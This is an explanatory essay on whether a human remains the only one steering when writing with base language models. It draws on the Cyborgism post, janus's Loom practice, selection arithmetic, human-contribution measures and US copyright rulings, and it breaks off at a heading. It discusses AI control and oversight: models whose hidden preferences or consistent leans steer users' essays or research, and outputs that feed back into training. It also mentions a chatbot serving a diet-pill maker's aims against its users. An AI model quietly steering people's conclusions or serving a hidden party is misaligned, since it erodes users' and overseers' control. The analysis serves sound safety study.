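# Does the Human Stay in Control When Thinking and Writing with an AI?

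## The claim that the human is the only one steering

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces a likely continuation. People use these programs to write essays, stories, code and research notes, and many take quick turns with the model, each adding a few sentences at a time. How much control the person keeps over the result matters to anyone who writes this way. It also matters for AI safety, because some researchers have proposed close collaboration with a model as a way to get useful thinking out of AI without handing over control.

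Suppose someone is writing an essay on whether their town should close its high street to cars, and has no firm view yet. They write an opening paragraph and stop at the words "What matters most here is". The model produces three continuations. One is about lost trade for the shops, another is about the air outside the primary school, and the third digresses into the history of the street. The writer picks the one about the school. Everything the model produces next is based on a text that includes that sentence, so most of the new continuations mention children's health, and after ten more picks the essay recommends closing the street.

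The person made every pick and could have rejected all three of the model's continuations at any step. But the model wrote nearly every sentence, and a consideration missing from its continuations could enter the text only if the person thought of it unaided. The first pick also partly determined the later ones, because it changed the text that the model was continuing.

Some terms make the question easier to handle. *Steering* means influencing where a piece of writing or reasoning ends up, in line with one's own aims, by acting at the points where it could go different ways. A *tight feedback loop* is work in which person and model respond to each other every few sentences or steps, so that each one's output becomes the other's input. The *sole-steering claim* is the claim that in a well-built loop of this kind the human's preferences are the only ones that direct the outcome. Its sharpest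 statement comes from Nicholas Kees and janus, in *Cyborgism* (2023), a post that appeared in February of that year on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two linked websites where researchers discuss the risks of AI. (Kees's full name is Nicholas Kees Dupuis; janus is a forum name.)

### Base models, assistant models and Loom

The claim is about *base models*, which few people now use directly. A base model is a language model trained only to predict text. It assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next in a document. A sampling program draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the document, and runs the model again on the result. No step checks whether the text is true, helpful or finished. The text tends to continue in the way it opened, whether as a physics lecture or a quarrel between two sisters.

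Kees and janus call such a system a *simulator*, a term janus introduced in 2022. In their definition, a simulator predicts how a system's state will evolve, and someone then updates the state by sampling from the prediction. For a base model, the state is the document. The lecturer and the sisters are characters inside the simulation, and the model can produce text for any of them without having their goals.

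An *assistant model* is a language model with further training, partly on human approval, that makes it answer as a helpful character. At the time of the post, developers usually used reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare or rate outputs and developers train the model towards the preferred ones. Kees and janus wrote that anyone who spends time with both kinds of model will notice a difference in quality. ChatGPT, their example of an assistant model, plays one limited character that tries to answer questions and tends to answer them in the same sort of way each time. They also held that such training gradually makes a model more goal-directed, so that everything the user gets from it is shaped by the preferences and biases of a process the user cannot inspect.

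Their argument for sole steering depends on a premise that, by their own account, no longer holds for assistant models, so it covers only base models. Most people who write with AI in 2026 use assistant models, or agents that carry out whole tasks, and the claim would need other support to apply to them.

*Loom*, which janus built after getting direct access to the base model GPT-3, is an interface that shows many continuations of a text as a tree. From any point in a document, the user can ask for several continuations, compare them, discard the bad ones, edit, continue from a good one, or go back up the tree and try again. Kees and janus give two reasons for working this way. The user can curate the text as the model generates it, cutting branches that drift and keeping those that serve the user's intentions. The user also sees a sample of what the model could have written from the same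 beginning, and so learns over time how it tends to behave. In janus's practice, most of the control came from choosing among outputs, with little writing by hand.

All this is meant as *augmentation*, which is using AI to extend what a person can think or write while the person keeps directing the work. The opposite is *delegation*, in which a person hands a task to an AI system that chooses its own steps and returns a result. Kees and janus consider two candidates for a middle ground, both from a taxonomy by the writer Scott Alexander: the genie, which carries out an order and then waits, and the oracle, which answers a question and then waits. They think both are close to agents, and that the main difference, the waiting, is small. A genie needs every skill an agent would need to carry out the same order, and a good oracle has to break a question into parts and follow a line of reasoning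 without getting lost. *The Compleat Cybornaut* (2023), an introduction for newcomers by ukc10014, Jozdien and Nicholas Kees, describes the intended division of labour, in which the model contributes its general-purpose intelligence and the human keeps agency, planning and forming goals.

### How the argument runs

Kees and janus first describe thinking in general, then turn to the joint system of human and model. Their argument has these steps:

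1. Thinking is a path through many small mental moves. The moves follow structured rules, and only some of them come from the thinker's preferences.
2. What makes something an agent is that its preferences influence the path at critical points. One such nudge does little. Many nudges in the same direction add up, and the thinking arrives somewhere the agent wanted to go.
3. A base model has no preferences that coordinate its output in this way. Its text has plenty of structure, but the structure serves no destination.
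4. A person with suitable tools can act at the critical points of the model's text.
5. So when a person works with a base model, one set of preferences coordinates the whole path, and "the human is the only one steering".

The third step rests on how base models learn. Kees and janus describe the model as *myopic*, meaning that at each point it treats the text so far as something that has already happened and predicts what follows. To push the text towards some later outcome, it would have to predict less accurately, and they hold that it never does so deliberately. A footnote adds that while working on the next token, the model may also compute things about much later tokens, since training rewards internal states that help with later predictions too. They don't count this as steering, because the model still makes the best prediction it can. "Myopic" here therefore describes what the model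 optimises rather than how far ahead it computes.

The last step is harder to accept as it stands. Kees and janus compare prompting a base model to rolling a ball over an uneven surface. The motion obeys strict laws, but the further the ball rolls, the harder it is to predict where it will stop. Although the surface has no preferences, it does much to determine where the ball ends up. Steps 1 to 3 rule out any other party with aims, but the person could still have little effect on where the text goes.

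Kees and janus partly cover this gap by defining a "cyborg" as a process in which the operator has specialised tools and deep intuitions about the model, and can predict its behaviour well enough that the tools extend the operator's agency. The model's tendencies then matter less, because the operator knows them. But the claim now depends on the operator's skill, which has to be checked for each person. It also matters whether the model's tendencies consistently favour one direction. If its continuations scatter in every direction, a moderately attentive user can correct for them. A consistent bias would add up over many steps, just as an agent's nudges do in step 2, whether or not it counts as an aim.

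### Why the safety case needed it

The post was a response to OpenAI's recently published proposal to hand more and more alignment research (work on making AI systems do what people intend) to automated assistants, with humans mostly overseeing them. Kees and janus expected that, unless people coordinated to prevent it, humanity would eventually lose control of its long-term future to one or more powerful autonomous agents. They wanted to get as much useful thinking as possible out of AI before then, without making that loss of control happen sooner.

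On their view, automated assistants fail this test in two ways. First, to turn a base model into a good assistant, developers have to add the goal-directedness, long-term coherence, awareness of present reality, and robustness that it lacks. A base model would need the same traits to become a dangerous agent, so the work speeds up the development of what it is meant to guard against. Second, once an agent takes part in research, its preferences can influence that research. This is harmless as long as they match the researchers' own, but they are almost always hidden inside a neural network, where nobody can check them.

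A human joined to a base model avoids both objections if the human is the only source of direction. If some of the direction comes from the model, the researchers have delegated without knowing it. Sole human steering distinguishes the proposal from the plan its proponents criticise, so most of the safety case would fail if the claim were false.

Kees and janus did not treat it as settled that the human is the only one steering. They wrote that usefulness and agency tend to go together, and gave the example of a missile. Its designer can improve the shape and the aiming but cannot foresee the wind, so adding a computer that corrects the course in flight helps a great deal. Each step like that makes the tool more useful and a little more goal-directed. They thought that requiring human approval before the system acts does not settle the matter either, because someone who builds a system to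 do what agents do has probably built an agent in a new way. They also foresaw a temptation to record the choices that people make in the loop and train a model to make them instead.

A commenter on the post pointed out that certain fears about long conversations with language models don't apply to base models, whose predictions never affected their training data. The commenter added that those fears might apply to some of the post's proposals, such as custom models trained on a user's personal and interaction data. A model that has learned from its user's reactions is no longer the preference-free predictor described in step 3.

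Kees and janus's most important admission was that people might build human-in-the-loop systems in which the human is not the source of agency. They called this "a significant risk" and connected it to the lack of any formal account of what agency is. They wanted a way to identify exactly which systems to avoid. Without one, the safeguard is researchers' good judgement. They also conceded that much of the evidence that the method works at all was anecdotal.

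### The dispute under the post

One commenter, probably the machine-learning researcher David Scott Krueger, wrote that the most fundamental objection to becoming a cyborg is that we don't know how to say whether someone retains control over the cyborg they become a part of. The identification is based on a later comment, in which metasemi names Krueger as having started one of the threads that raise questions about control. Kees Dupuis agreed that the objection was important. Dupuis replied that "the whole point" was to work out how to make systems in which the human remains fully in control, so answering the question seemed critical to success.

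The body of the post defines a cyborg partly by the human being the only one steering. The reply candidly describes this as a design goal instead, and the builders do not yet have a way to tell whether they have reached it.

Another participant thought the objection applied almost entirely at a personal level. In their view, a person might have reasons not to merge with a machine, but a passive AI poses no more alignment risk than any other technology. The objector disagreed, arguing that if someone becomes a cyborg without understanding what they are doing, the person could end up in control, the machine part could, or the result could be something in between. Only the first outcome seemed to the objector likely to be aligned enough.

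Another commenter, whose name is uncertain, thought "something in the middle" was the wrong description and that the failure would look less like a struggle for power and more like "an emergent goal structure that wasn't really present in either part". The comment gives no example, but the high-street essay can serve as one. Its author began without a view, and a base model has no stake in traffic policy. The essay still ended up as advocacy, because each pick narrowed the continuations that followed, and those continuations made the next pick more natural. If failures take this form, the post's argument doesn't protect against them, because it only shows that the model is not an opponent.

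The same commenter was fairly optimistic about the problem overall, because a cyborg without agentic parts changes gradually, its human half limits how much damage it can do, and people have long experience with technologies that influence how they think.

metasemi took both sides at once: that the human does the steering "captures an important truth", and the same sentence, "stated unconditionally, is false". In metasemi's reading of the authors' diagram of thought as a journey, steering goes on within the model's share of the path as well. The comment asks in what ways the roles of human and model are symmetrical, how that will change as models improve, and what to make of cases where simulated characters do seem to pursue goals. metasemi nonetheless shared the authors' hunch that for a decade or more this way of working could amplify human agency, and asked for a deep investigation to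 turn the hunch into knowledge or refute it.

In a comment, metasemi mentioned a case that the sole-steering argument does not cover, a specialised chatbot from an unscrupulous maker of diet pills. The bot can serve its maker's aims without having preferences of its own, because those aims entered it through its training or instructions. Even if only humans have aims, the user would still not be the only one steering.

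Neither the post nor these comments report an experiment. The comments show where the argument has gaps, but not how often those gaps affect people in practice.

### A two-way test

The following test of whether the human is the only one steering is this reference's own; neither Kees and janus nor their commenters proposed it. It varies one ingredient in the definition of steering at a time, first changing the model while the person's aim stays fixed, then changing the aim while the model stays fixed, to see which change affects the result.

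Suppose many people write essays about whether to close the high street. Half aim to argue for closure and half against it. In each half, some write with model A and some with model B. Readers who don't know the writers' aims or which model they used score each essay from 0 (completely against closure) to 10 (completely for it). The numbers below are invented average scores for three possible worlds.

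| | Aim for, model A | Aim for, model B | Aim against, model A | Aim against, model B | Shift from changing the aim | Shift from changing the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person steers | 8 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| The model sets the direction | 7 | 3 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Both matter | 9 | 6 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 3 |

A single continuation is partly random, so detecting a lean in the model requires averaging over many sessions. Random differences between essays cancel out in the average, but the model's lean remains.

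The test can fail when both models lean the same way, perhaps because their developers trained them on similar text. Swapping one for the other then changes nothing, which wrongly suggests that neither influences the writer. A comparison group that writes without a model guards against this error. If people who oppose closure score 2 on their own and 5 with either model, the models are shifting their scores.

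The result also depends on which feature of the text one scores. The undecided essayist did want to write a good essay. Two models could lead that person to two good essays with opposite recommendations, in which case the person's aim would determine the quality and the model would determine the recommendation. A claim that someone "is in control" of a text is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which features they control.

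The test measures influence but does not show whether it comes from the model's own aims, its slanted habits, or its owner's commercial interests. The distinction matters for the sole-steering claim as Kees and janus state it, because their claim is about preferences. But all three take away some of a writer's control over whether the essay comes out as intended.

### Three things that control can mean

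Applying the test requires choosing a result to examine, and the text is only one option. People who say the human stays in control may mean any of three things, and one can be true without the others.

*Control of the text* is the simplest kind of control. A person has it when the document matches their aims and would have come out differently if those aims had been different. The table above measures this kind of control, and Loom supports it by letting the person choose which branches to keep and which to cut.

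*Control of one's own beliefs and aims* concerns the person's beliefs and aims after the session. Steps 1 to 5 treat the human's preferences as given and cover only whether they direct the path. In practice the path also affects the preferences. Kees and janus count this as a benefit when they suggest using a model to provoke uncommon thoughts in a researcher who is stuck, and janus reports almost always expecting the purpose of a text to change while writing it. People change their minds in good conversations too, so a changed aim does not prove that the person lost control. But if a writer's aim drifts towards what the text has become, the final text will fit the aim perfectly, and anyone who asks only at the end will find complete control. One therefore has to record what the person believed and wanted beforehand. The two-way test can then use the person's later opinion, instead of the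 essay, as its result.

*Felt control* is a person's own sense of being in charge, and some comments under *Cyborgism* report it. One reader felt "most completely myself" while intertwining thoughts with those of an AI in AI Dungeon, a text-adventure game that ran on GPT-3. Flipnash, who had also worked with branching texts, described a state in which the barrier between one's thoughts and the generated text disappears, much as a player stops noticing the game controller. Flipnash warned that a person this immersed can be hurt by what the generated characters say, loses sleep easily, and can follow a model down a branch of despairing thoughts, because the model will go on continuing them.

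janus had experienced the same loss of boundary and had designed interfaces on purpose to bring it about, on the principle that a good interface should be invisible. The post has the same ambition, since it hopes that people will learn to steer a model "as if it were a part of their own cognition". A feeling of seamless control is therefore something the design tries to produce, which makes it poor evidence that the control is real. Once the boundary has dropped out of awareness, the writer also has less occasion to ask which of the ideas on the page came from where.

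Yet Loom also works against the immersion by showing many continuations at once. janus found that this made it easier not to be moved by any one of them, because it showed how arbitrary each was, "just one among an inexhaustible array of possible worlds", though the ones that felt true still had an effect. Seeing the alternatives may make a writer feel less at one with the text while giving them more ways to change where it goes.

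## How much control comes from choosing among a model's outputs

On Loom, janus steered mostly by *selection*, choosing among the model's outputs without writing them. In an appendix to *Cyborgism*, janus gives the fullest description of the practice.

### One practised user's account

janus began in the summer of 2020 with AI Dungeon, and soon let GPT-3 write with little interruption, retrying or cutting short any continuation that spoiled the characters or the period. The first continuation was typically far worse than what the model could produce after more tries. But each retry took about 15 seconds, and the interface had no way to keep two branches of one story. janus therefore built a web application that ran many games in parallel and showed up to a dozen continuations of the same text at once. The stories improved so much that janus was at times almost convinced that someone had upgraded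 the model. Nobody had.

In the resulting method, janus asks for continuations until one is good enough, picks it, reads on to the next place worth branching, usually within a paragraph, and repeats the process. janus requests fewer than 5 continuations on average at each point, but sometimes more than 100. janus's own additions are mostly fragments, such as the first half of a sentence or a single word. The largest tree janus has made this way is about 10,000 pages long, and its longest branch is about 300 pages.

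janus reports both strong control and a limit on it. janus could steer the text anywhere "without having to write a word", and could constrain any variable, but "could only constrain so much at once". The example is a story in which a character broke off a fight to explain how a "Loom of Time" wove reality. janus branched the story and prodded another character to ask for more. Further down one of the branches an operating manual for the Loom turned up, and it put into words the interface that janus had been groping towards. janus had been selecting for some revelation about that puzzle, but had neither chosen nor foreseen the story around it, or even that it would be a manual.

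janus's account is good evidence that this way of working exists and that a practised person can get text they value from it. The limit janus reports is also credible, because janus was recommending the method and had no reason to invent a weakness. The account is much weaker evidence about what caused the results. janus was sure that the manual could not have appeared without the earlier picks, but reports no rerun of the story with someone else choosing or with random choices. Anyone who looks for meaning in thousands of pages will find some, and afterwards it is hard to tell what they had been looking for from what they recognised only when it appeared. The figures are also one person's estimates, almost entirely from base models. janus adds that GPT-3 had given little direct help with alignment research, the work for which *Cyborgism* recommends the method.

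Because Loom stores the branches, the two-way test would be easy to run there. People with different aims would start from the same text, and in one more group a random number generator would make the choices.

### The share of a text that a choice supplies

Some arithmetic shows how large janus's kind of control could be. The numbers in this part and the next two are assumed for illustration and do not describe any particular model.

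A *bit* is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Choosing one of N options supplies at most log₂(N) bits, which is 2.3 bits for 5 options and 6.6 bits for 100. The choice supplies the full amount only if every option was equally likely to be picked. Someone who takes the first of five options 80% of the time, and otherwise picks evenly among the rest, supplies about 1.1 bits per choice on average.

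Suppose a paragraph has 100 tokens that carry an average of 2 bits each, or 200 bits in total. A person who picks the paragraph from 5 candidates supplies about 1 per cent of that information, and one who picks it from 100 supplies about 3 per cent. Over twenty paragraphs, a person who writes nothing and always picks from 5 candidates supplies at most 46 of the 4,000 bits. The rest comes from the model's predictions and the random draws.

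A writer who supplies only about 1 per cent of a text's information by choosing among a model's continuations can still decide what the text recommends. Whether an essay favours or opposes closing the high street is at most one bit of information. If 70 per cent of the model's continuations at some point favour closure and 30 per cent oppose it, a writer who opposes closure and sees five continuations will find at least one on their side 83 per cent of the time. A writer who favours closure will almost always find one. The two can start from the same prompt, use the same model, and end up with essays that recommend opposite things.

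If 95 per cent of the continuations favour closure, however, the opponent finds a usable one among five only 23 per cent of the time. The choice still carries the same number of bits, but the writer has much less influence over the recommendation.

### Features that rarely come up

If each continuation has a feature with probability p, at least one of N continuations has it with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

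| Continuations read | Most bits one choice can supply | Chance of seeing a 1-in-10 feature | Chance of seeing a 1-in-1,000 feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.3 | 41% | 0.5% |
| 22 | 4.5 | 90% | 2% |
| 100 | 6.6 | over 99.9% | 10% |
| 2,302 | 11.2 | practically certain | 90% |

Each additional bit of selection doubles the number of continuations a writer has to read. If a writer wants ten independent features, each with an even chance of being present, only one continuation in 1,024 will have them all on average. Five continuations are enough to select for about two such features. This is probably the difficulty janus ran into when trying to constrain many variables at once.

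Branching often makes rare results much easier to reach. Suppose a 1-in-1,000 passage takes three paragraphs to develop, and each paragraph has a 1-in-10 chance of moving the text the right way, given that the one before did. Someone who generates only whole passages needs 2,302 of them, or 6,906 paragraphs, for a 90 per cent chance of success. Someone who chooses after every paragraph needs 32 continuations at each of the three steps, or 96 paragraphs in all, for the same chance. janus's manual seems to have developed this way, from one character mentioning the Loom and another asking about it. Branching helps less when a person doesn't yet know what they are looking for, because they have to recognise which early steps are promising.

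Steering a model by writing takes less effort than steering it by selection. If the model gives a certain word a probability of 1 in 1,000, a person who relies on selection will read about 1,000 continuations on average before it appears in that place, but could type it in a second. janus's half-sentences and single words may therefore have steered the text far more than their length suggests, because a person can add words that the model was unlikely to produce. An experiment on selection would have to forbid such edits or count them separately.

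A writer can't choose a continuation that the model never produces, however many they read. Very unlikely continuations are also out of reach in practice, because people stop reading long before the two-thousandth. As with the high-street essay, the writer then has to supply the missing idea. Assistant models offer even less choice, because their answers tend to vary less from one sample to the next.

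### Many features at once, and a model that leans

Most continuations are better or worse in several respects at once. If the model's continuations vary in one feature, such as warmth of tone, according to a normal distribution (the bell curve), the best of 5 is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, higher than about 88 per cent of continuations. The best of 100 is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so reading twenty times as many continuations roughly doubles the gain.

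Suppose the writer cares equally about d independent features, each measured in standard deviations, and picks the continuation with the highest total score. The total has a standard deviation of √d, so the best of 5 continuations beats the average total by 1.16√d on average, or 1.16/√d per feature. With ten features, the gain is 0.37 standard deviations per feature, which is better than 64 per cent of continuations. On any single feature, the writer therefore does only slightly better than by taking the first continuation.

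Small gains add up if the writer makes them at every paragraph, but so does any steady drift in the model. Let each paragraph shift the essay's stance a little, and let the model's continuations lean towards closure by half a standard deviation on average. Three opponents of closure, each picking from five continuations, would fare very differently:

- One who judges continuations by their stance alone gains 1.16 and loses 0.5, and so moves the essay 0.66 standard deviations per paragraph in the intended direction.
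- One who weighs stance equally with nine other features gains 0.37 and loses 0.5. After twenty paragraphs the essay has moved 2.6 standard deviations towards closure, although its writer opposes closure and picked every paragraph.
- One who pays no attention to stance while picking ends up 10 standard deviations towards closure.

A writer can also divide attention unequally among features. For independent features, the squares of the gains always add up to the same total, which for the best of 5 is 1.16², or about 1.35. Cancelling a lean of 0.5 uses 0.25 of that, less than a fifth, and leaves enough for a gain of 1.05 on something else. A writer who knows about a single lean can therefore correct it with little loss elsewhere, and knowing about it helps more than seeing extra continuations. Cancelling ten separate leans of 0.37 would use up the whole total, leaving no gain on anything else.

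The features of real paragraphs are rarely independent. If warm paragraphs also tend to be vague, a writer who wants warmth and precision will do worse than these figures indicate, and a writer who doesn't mind vagueness will do better. Each pick also changes what the model offers next, so an early gain or loss can grow, which this simple sum doesn't include.

### Measuring the human share

Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation*, proposed a way to calculate how much of a finished text comes from the person. They start from *self-information*, which measures how surprising a text is to a model. If the model gives text y the probability p(y), its self-information is I(y) = −log p(y). They then calculate the surprise again with the person's input x in front of the model, which gives I(y|x). The difference, I(x;y) = I(y) − I(y|x), is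 the part of the surprise that the input removes. Human contribution is that part as a share of the whole:

human contribution = I(x;y) / I(y)

If a model assigns a paragraph 200 bits without the prompt and 150 bits with it, the human contribution is 50/200, or 25 per cent.

To test the measure, Xie and colleagues took 2,000 each of paper abstracts, news articles, patent abstracts and poems. They had language models polish the complete text, write a new version from a summary, or write one from only a title or a subject of two to four words. The measured human contribution fell as the models were given less to work from. This held when the researchers changed the writing style or calculated the probabilities with a different model from the one that wrote the text. Adding an instruction such as "Mimic human writing" did not noticeably inflate the score. In a sample of real ChatGPT conversations,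 one request to edit a text scored 92.86 per cent and one request for creative writing scored 16.14 per cent.

Xie and colleagues also compared the measure with human judgement. Three annotators looked at 1,500 pairs of inputs and outputs and said which member of each pair showed the higher human contribution. The majority agreed with the measure in 95.93 per cent of cases. The comparison included only pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.1, which removed the closest calls, and most of the disagreements involved gaps below 0.2. Xie and colleagues also asked the annotators to judge how much of the output's information came from the human input. The high agreement therefore shows that the measure tracks what people mean by a share of information, but the annotators did not judge who had determined the direction of the text.

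A second version of the measure needs only the finished text. It estimates the least a person must have supplied for the model to write that text with reasonable probability, and it matched the annotators in 92.87 per cent of the same pairs. This version is useful when nobody has kept the prompts, but its score is even less informative about what the person did. A text that the model could easily have written from a title gets a low score even if someone dictated it word for word.

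Selection is the clearest of several reasons why a share of information differs from a share of control. The two writers with opposite views on the high street gave the model the same prompt, and the formula doesn't count their choices between outputs because those choices are not part of x. A text therefore has the same score whether it was the first output or the best of a hundred. Xie and colleagues partly recognise this, warning that a person's selection, editing and compilation may be significant creative input where copyright is concerned. One could add the bits of each choice to the human side, but 2.3 bits in 200 would hardly change the score, even though the choice could reverse the text's recommendation.

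Measuring a person's contribution by information also treats all details alike. If a person supplies a complete essay and the model, while polishing it, changes "should close" to "should not close", the measured human contribution remains very high even though the essay now argues against the person's position.

Raising a model's sampling temperature, which makes its word choices more varied, can lower a person's share of the information while giving them more to choose from. When Xie and colleagues raised the temperature, the measured human contribution fell. That is right for a person who sends one prompt and accepts the result. But for janus, variety between samples makes steering by selection possible, and janus gives it as one reason for preferring base models.

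### The Copyright Office's answer

The U.S. Copyright Office has addressed the related question of whether someone who prompts a model and picks from the results is the author of the output. Its January 2025 report, *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2*, concluded that "prompts alone do not provide sufficient human control" to make the user an author (quoted in IPWatchdog's *Part Two*, 2025). The Office limited that conclusion to the technology generally available at the time.

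Its reasoning draws on older cases about people who direct the work of others. In one, a nonprofit organisation conceived a sculpture and hired an artist to make it. The courts treated the artist as an author, and held that the organisation did not become one by commissioning the piece and giving detailed suggestions. In another, a man told a printer in specific detail how to rescale and combine a set of maps, and the court held that the man was the author because the printer had not changed the substance of his expression. So a person's claim to authorship weakens as they leave more decisions to whoever carries out their instructions.

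The US Copyright Office thinks a generative model determines a great deal of its output. The Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report; Part 2* describes a demonstration in which a generated picture of a cat contained what the prompt specified, but also a breed, a pose, a facial expression and an incongruous human hand that the prompt had not mentioned. The Office added that authorship depends on the degree of human control and is compatible with some randomness. It also rejected the argument that a person becomes the author by prompting repeatedly until something acceptable appears. It called this "re-rolling the dice", because another attempt gives the person no more control over how the system turns a prompt into an image. Illusion of More's *USCO Issues 2nd Report on Artificial Intelligence* quotes the Office's view that the final output reflects the user's "acceptance"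 of the system's interpretation.

The best-known case is *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, an image that Jason Allen made with the image generator Midjourney and that won a prize at the Colorado State Fair in 2022. Allen told the US Copyright Office that he had entered revisions and prompts at least 624 times. After generating hundreds of images, he selected and cropped one "acceptable" panel out of four, then removed flaws in Photoshop and enlarged the result with another program. In September 2023 the Office's Review Board refused to register the work because Allen would not give up his claim to the AI-generated material (*Second Request for Reconsideration for Refusal to Register Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*). The Board held that his only contribution to the Midjourney image was the text prompt that produced it. It did not have enough information to decide whether the Photoshop edits deserved protection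 on their own.

The dice comparison is accurate for a single attempt but misleading for a series of them. A person who rolls a die until it shows six has no influence on any roll, but has complete control over the final number. Choosing among a model's outputs gives the same control over every feature the person insists on. The Office's description is accurate for the other features, such as the cat's breed, because the person accepts whatever the chosen output contains.

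Allen also revised his prompts instead of only rerunning the same one, and a new prompt changes which images are likely. He argues that his prompts were deliberate steps towards an image he had in mind. But he kept them confidential, so the Board could not compare successive prompts with the images they produced. That comparison could have shown whether he was working towards a fixed idea or changing his idea in response to the images.

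The Copyright Office does protect some kinds of choosing. *Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report* (2025) states the general rule that a human author must have determined sufficient expressive elements. According to Mondaq's *Copyrighting AI And Art* (2026), the Office accepts that a person can do this by creatively selecting, coordinating or arranging material in the outputs, or by creatively changing them. The Office once reissued a comic book's registration to cover the story and layout but not the AI-generated pictures. PC Gamer's *AI-generated images still can't be copyrighted* reports that in 2025 the creator of Invoke, an image tool, obtained copyright for an AI-generated image on the ground that it contained enough human authorship.

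It is hard to distinguish selection that copyright protects from mere acceptance of an output. *Copyright Office Report on Authorship & AI (PDF)* (2025), a commentary from ChatGPT Is Eating the World, welcomed the Office's openness to protecting selection, editing and adaptation, but disagreed that these can be separated from iterative prompting. A long text made on Loom would be hard to classify. Each pick alone looks like accepting a random output, but a few hundred picks in sequence, with small edits between them, look more like selection and arrangement.

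### The litigation in 2026

Allen sued the Office in federal court in Colorado in September 2024. *When 600 Prompts Still Aren't Enough* (Brooks, 2026) describes both positions. Allen compares Midjourney to a camera and relies on an 1884 Supreme Court decision that allowed copyright in a photograph because the photographer had posed the subject and arranged the costume and setting. The Office replies that prompts are ideas or instructions, that the system determines the final expression, and that time and repeated attempts cannot replace human creation. Both sides have asked the court to decide without a trial, and *Can Humans Claim Authorship Of AI-Assisted Artwork?* (Myers, 2026) describes the case as pending.

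In a second case, Ankit Sahni photographed a sunset over a building and had an AI program render it in the style of Van Gogh's *Starry Night*. The Office refused registration several times, and Sahni sued in California in May 2026. If Xie and colleagues' approach were extended to images, it would probably give Sahni a larger share than it would give someone who typed a short prompt, because Sahni supplied a whole picture as well as an instruction.

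The Supreme Court settled neither dispute in March 2026, when it declined to hear the appeal of Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist who had named his AI system as the sole author of an image. Thaler claimed no human contribution, so the courts did not have to decide how much would be enough. The Decoder's *Supreme Court AI copyright decision sounds sweeping but actually settles very little* makes this point, and adds that a Munich court denied protection to some AI-generated images because they were generic and nobody had reworked them, but left open the possibility of protection in cases with substantial human input.

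### Authorship and steering

A person can be the legal author of a text without having decided what it argues. The Office says that someone who uses a model to brainstorm or draft an outline, and then writes the work without incorporating the output, keeps full copyright. If the essayist had taken the whole argument about the high street from a model's outline and written every sentence themselves, the law would treat them as the sole author, even though the model had determined what the essay recommended.

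A person or organisation can also control a work without being its author. The organisation that commissioned the sculpture was not its author, but it may have got exactly the sculpture it wanted. Similarly, the base model code-davinci-002 generated the essay *language ex machina* from little more than a heading. The person who curated it on Loom, making occasional small edits, calls the model the author, but could still have steered the essay closely by choosing which of the model's sentences to keep.

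Copyright law deliberately leaves ideas unprotected so that others can use them. Ideas are what matter in *Cyborgism*, because its proponents want human preferences to direct research and care little about who phrased the results. The outcome of Allen's case would therefore not show whether a person who selects is the only one steering. People who write by selection can still use the Office's cat example as an exercise, by going through the finished text and asking whether they looked for each feature or merely let it pass.

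## Whether the model pulls in a direction of its own

Writers who check a finished text will find many features they merely accepted. If some of these features lean the same way across hundreds of texts, they may give the texts a direction that the writer did not choose. Kees and janus held that a base model has no preferences that could produce such a direction.

### What training on prediction rewards

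Their argument calls the model "myopic", a word that can refer to several properties. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* (2023), a forum post that both janus and Kees Dupuis reviewed, separates them. (GPT-4 wrote most of the post's text, while a person supplied the ideas and curated the output on Loom.)

Kees and janus noted that a model may compute things about later tokens while working on the next one. For instance, working out how the opponent would reply helps a model predict the next move in the record of a chess game. Preparing for a hard word may even make the model slightly less accurate on an easy word before it.

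The sole-steering claim depends on a narrower property, *consequence-blindness*, which means that the effects of a prediction don't influence what the model predicts. During pretraining the documents already exist, so the next word is the same whatever the model predicts. Training therefore doesn't reward the model for nudging a text towards an ending that is easier to predict.

A commenter on the post gives a small example, with numbers added here. Suppose every training document has two parts. The first part is 0 in half the documents and 1 in the rest. After a 0, the second part is always 0, but after a 1 it is hard to predict. If the model's guesses determined the text, it could make the second part easy to predict by always choosing 0 for the first. In training, however, the second part follows the document's real first part. If the model raises its probability of 0 for the first part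 from 50 to 90 per cent, its average error on that part rises from 1 bit to 1.74 bits, and its error on the second part doesn't change. Training therefore pushes the model back to 50 per cent.

This is a strong argument about what pretraining on human text rewards, but it doesn't prove that the trained model contains only the kind of computation that was rewarded. The post acknowledges this, but says the two are more likely to match when the training goal is prediction than when it is something else.

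### Characters with goals, and outputs that return as inputs

A predictor without goals can still write a character who has them. When it predicts people who seek power, its text will contain power-seeking, according to the post. In the high-street essay, that character is the implied author. Once the essay reads like a campaigner's work, an accurate predictor will select evidence as a campaigner would. The user can discard that continuation at any time, but until they do, the text serves a goal they may never have chosen.

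Another objection is that a model's outputs do affect its later inputs. *Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs* (2023), a post based mostly on the researcher Jan Kulveit's ideas, draws on active inference, a neuroscience theory that says an organism can reduce the mismatch between what it predicts and what it senses by revising its predictions or by acting on the world. A language model revises its predictions during training. But people also publish its text, carry out its plans and adopt its phrases, and its developers later train a new model on the resulting web pages.

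In the post's example, a computation inside a model produces an unusually good explanation of a formula. Many people learn the explanation from a chatbot and repeat it in papers and blogs. In the next training run, a model with the same computation predicts those texts well, so training reinforces the computation. The model's explanation has then "pulled" the world towards itself, although nothing in the process wanted that result. Kulveit and his collaborators were confident that outputs affect the world of text, moderately confident that the loop would close, and openly speculative about what would follow. Kulveit's related paper, *Bridging Predictive Minds*, concluded that language models still lacked a tight loop between acting and perceiving the effects of their actions.

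janus, in a reply to *Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs*, accepted the translation of simulators into the terms of active inference. *A case for LLMs as Self-predictors* (2026) goes further and interprets a model's tokens, together with what the surrounding software does with them, as actions that close a control loop.

In a Loom session, output becomes input within seconds, but the model's weights (the numbers that training sets) stay fixed, so nothing reinforces a sentence for what it led to. Kulveit's loop runs from one generation of models to the next and does involve training. It weakens the premise most for recent base models, because more of the text available for training now comes from other models. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* concedes that the case for consequence-blindness partly breaks down on such data and that nobody has worked out what replaces it.

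### A criterion for aims

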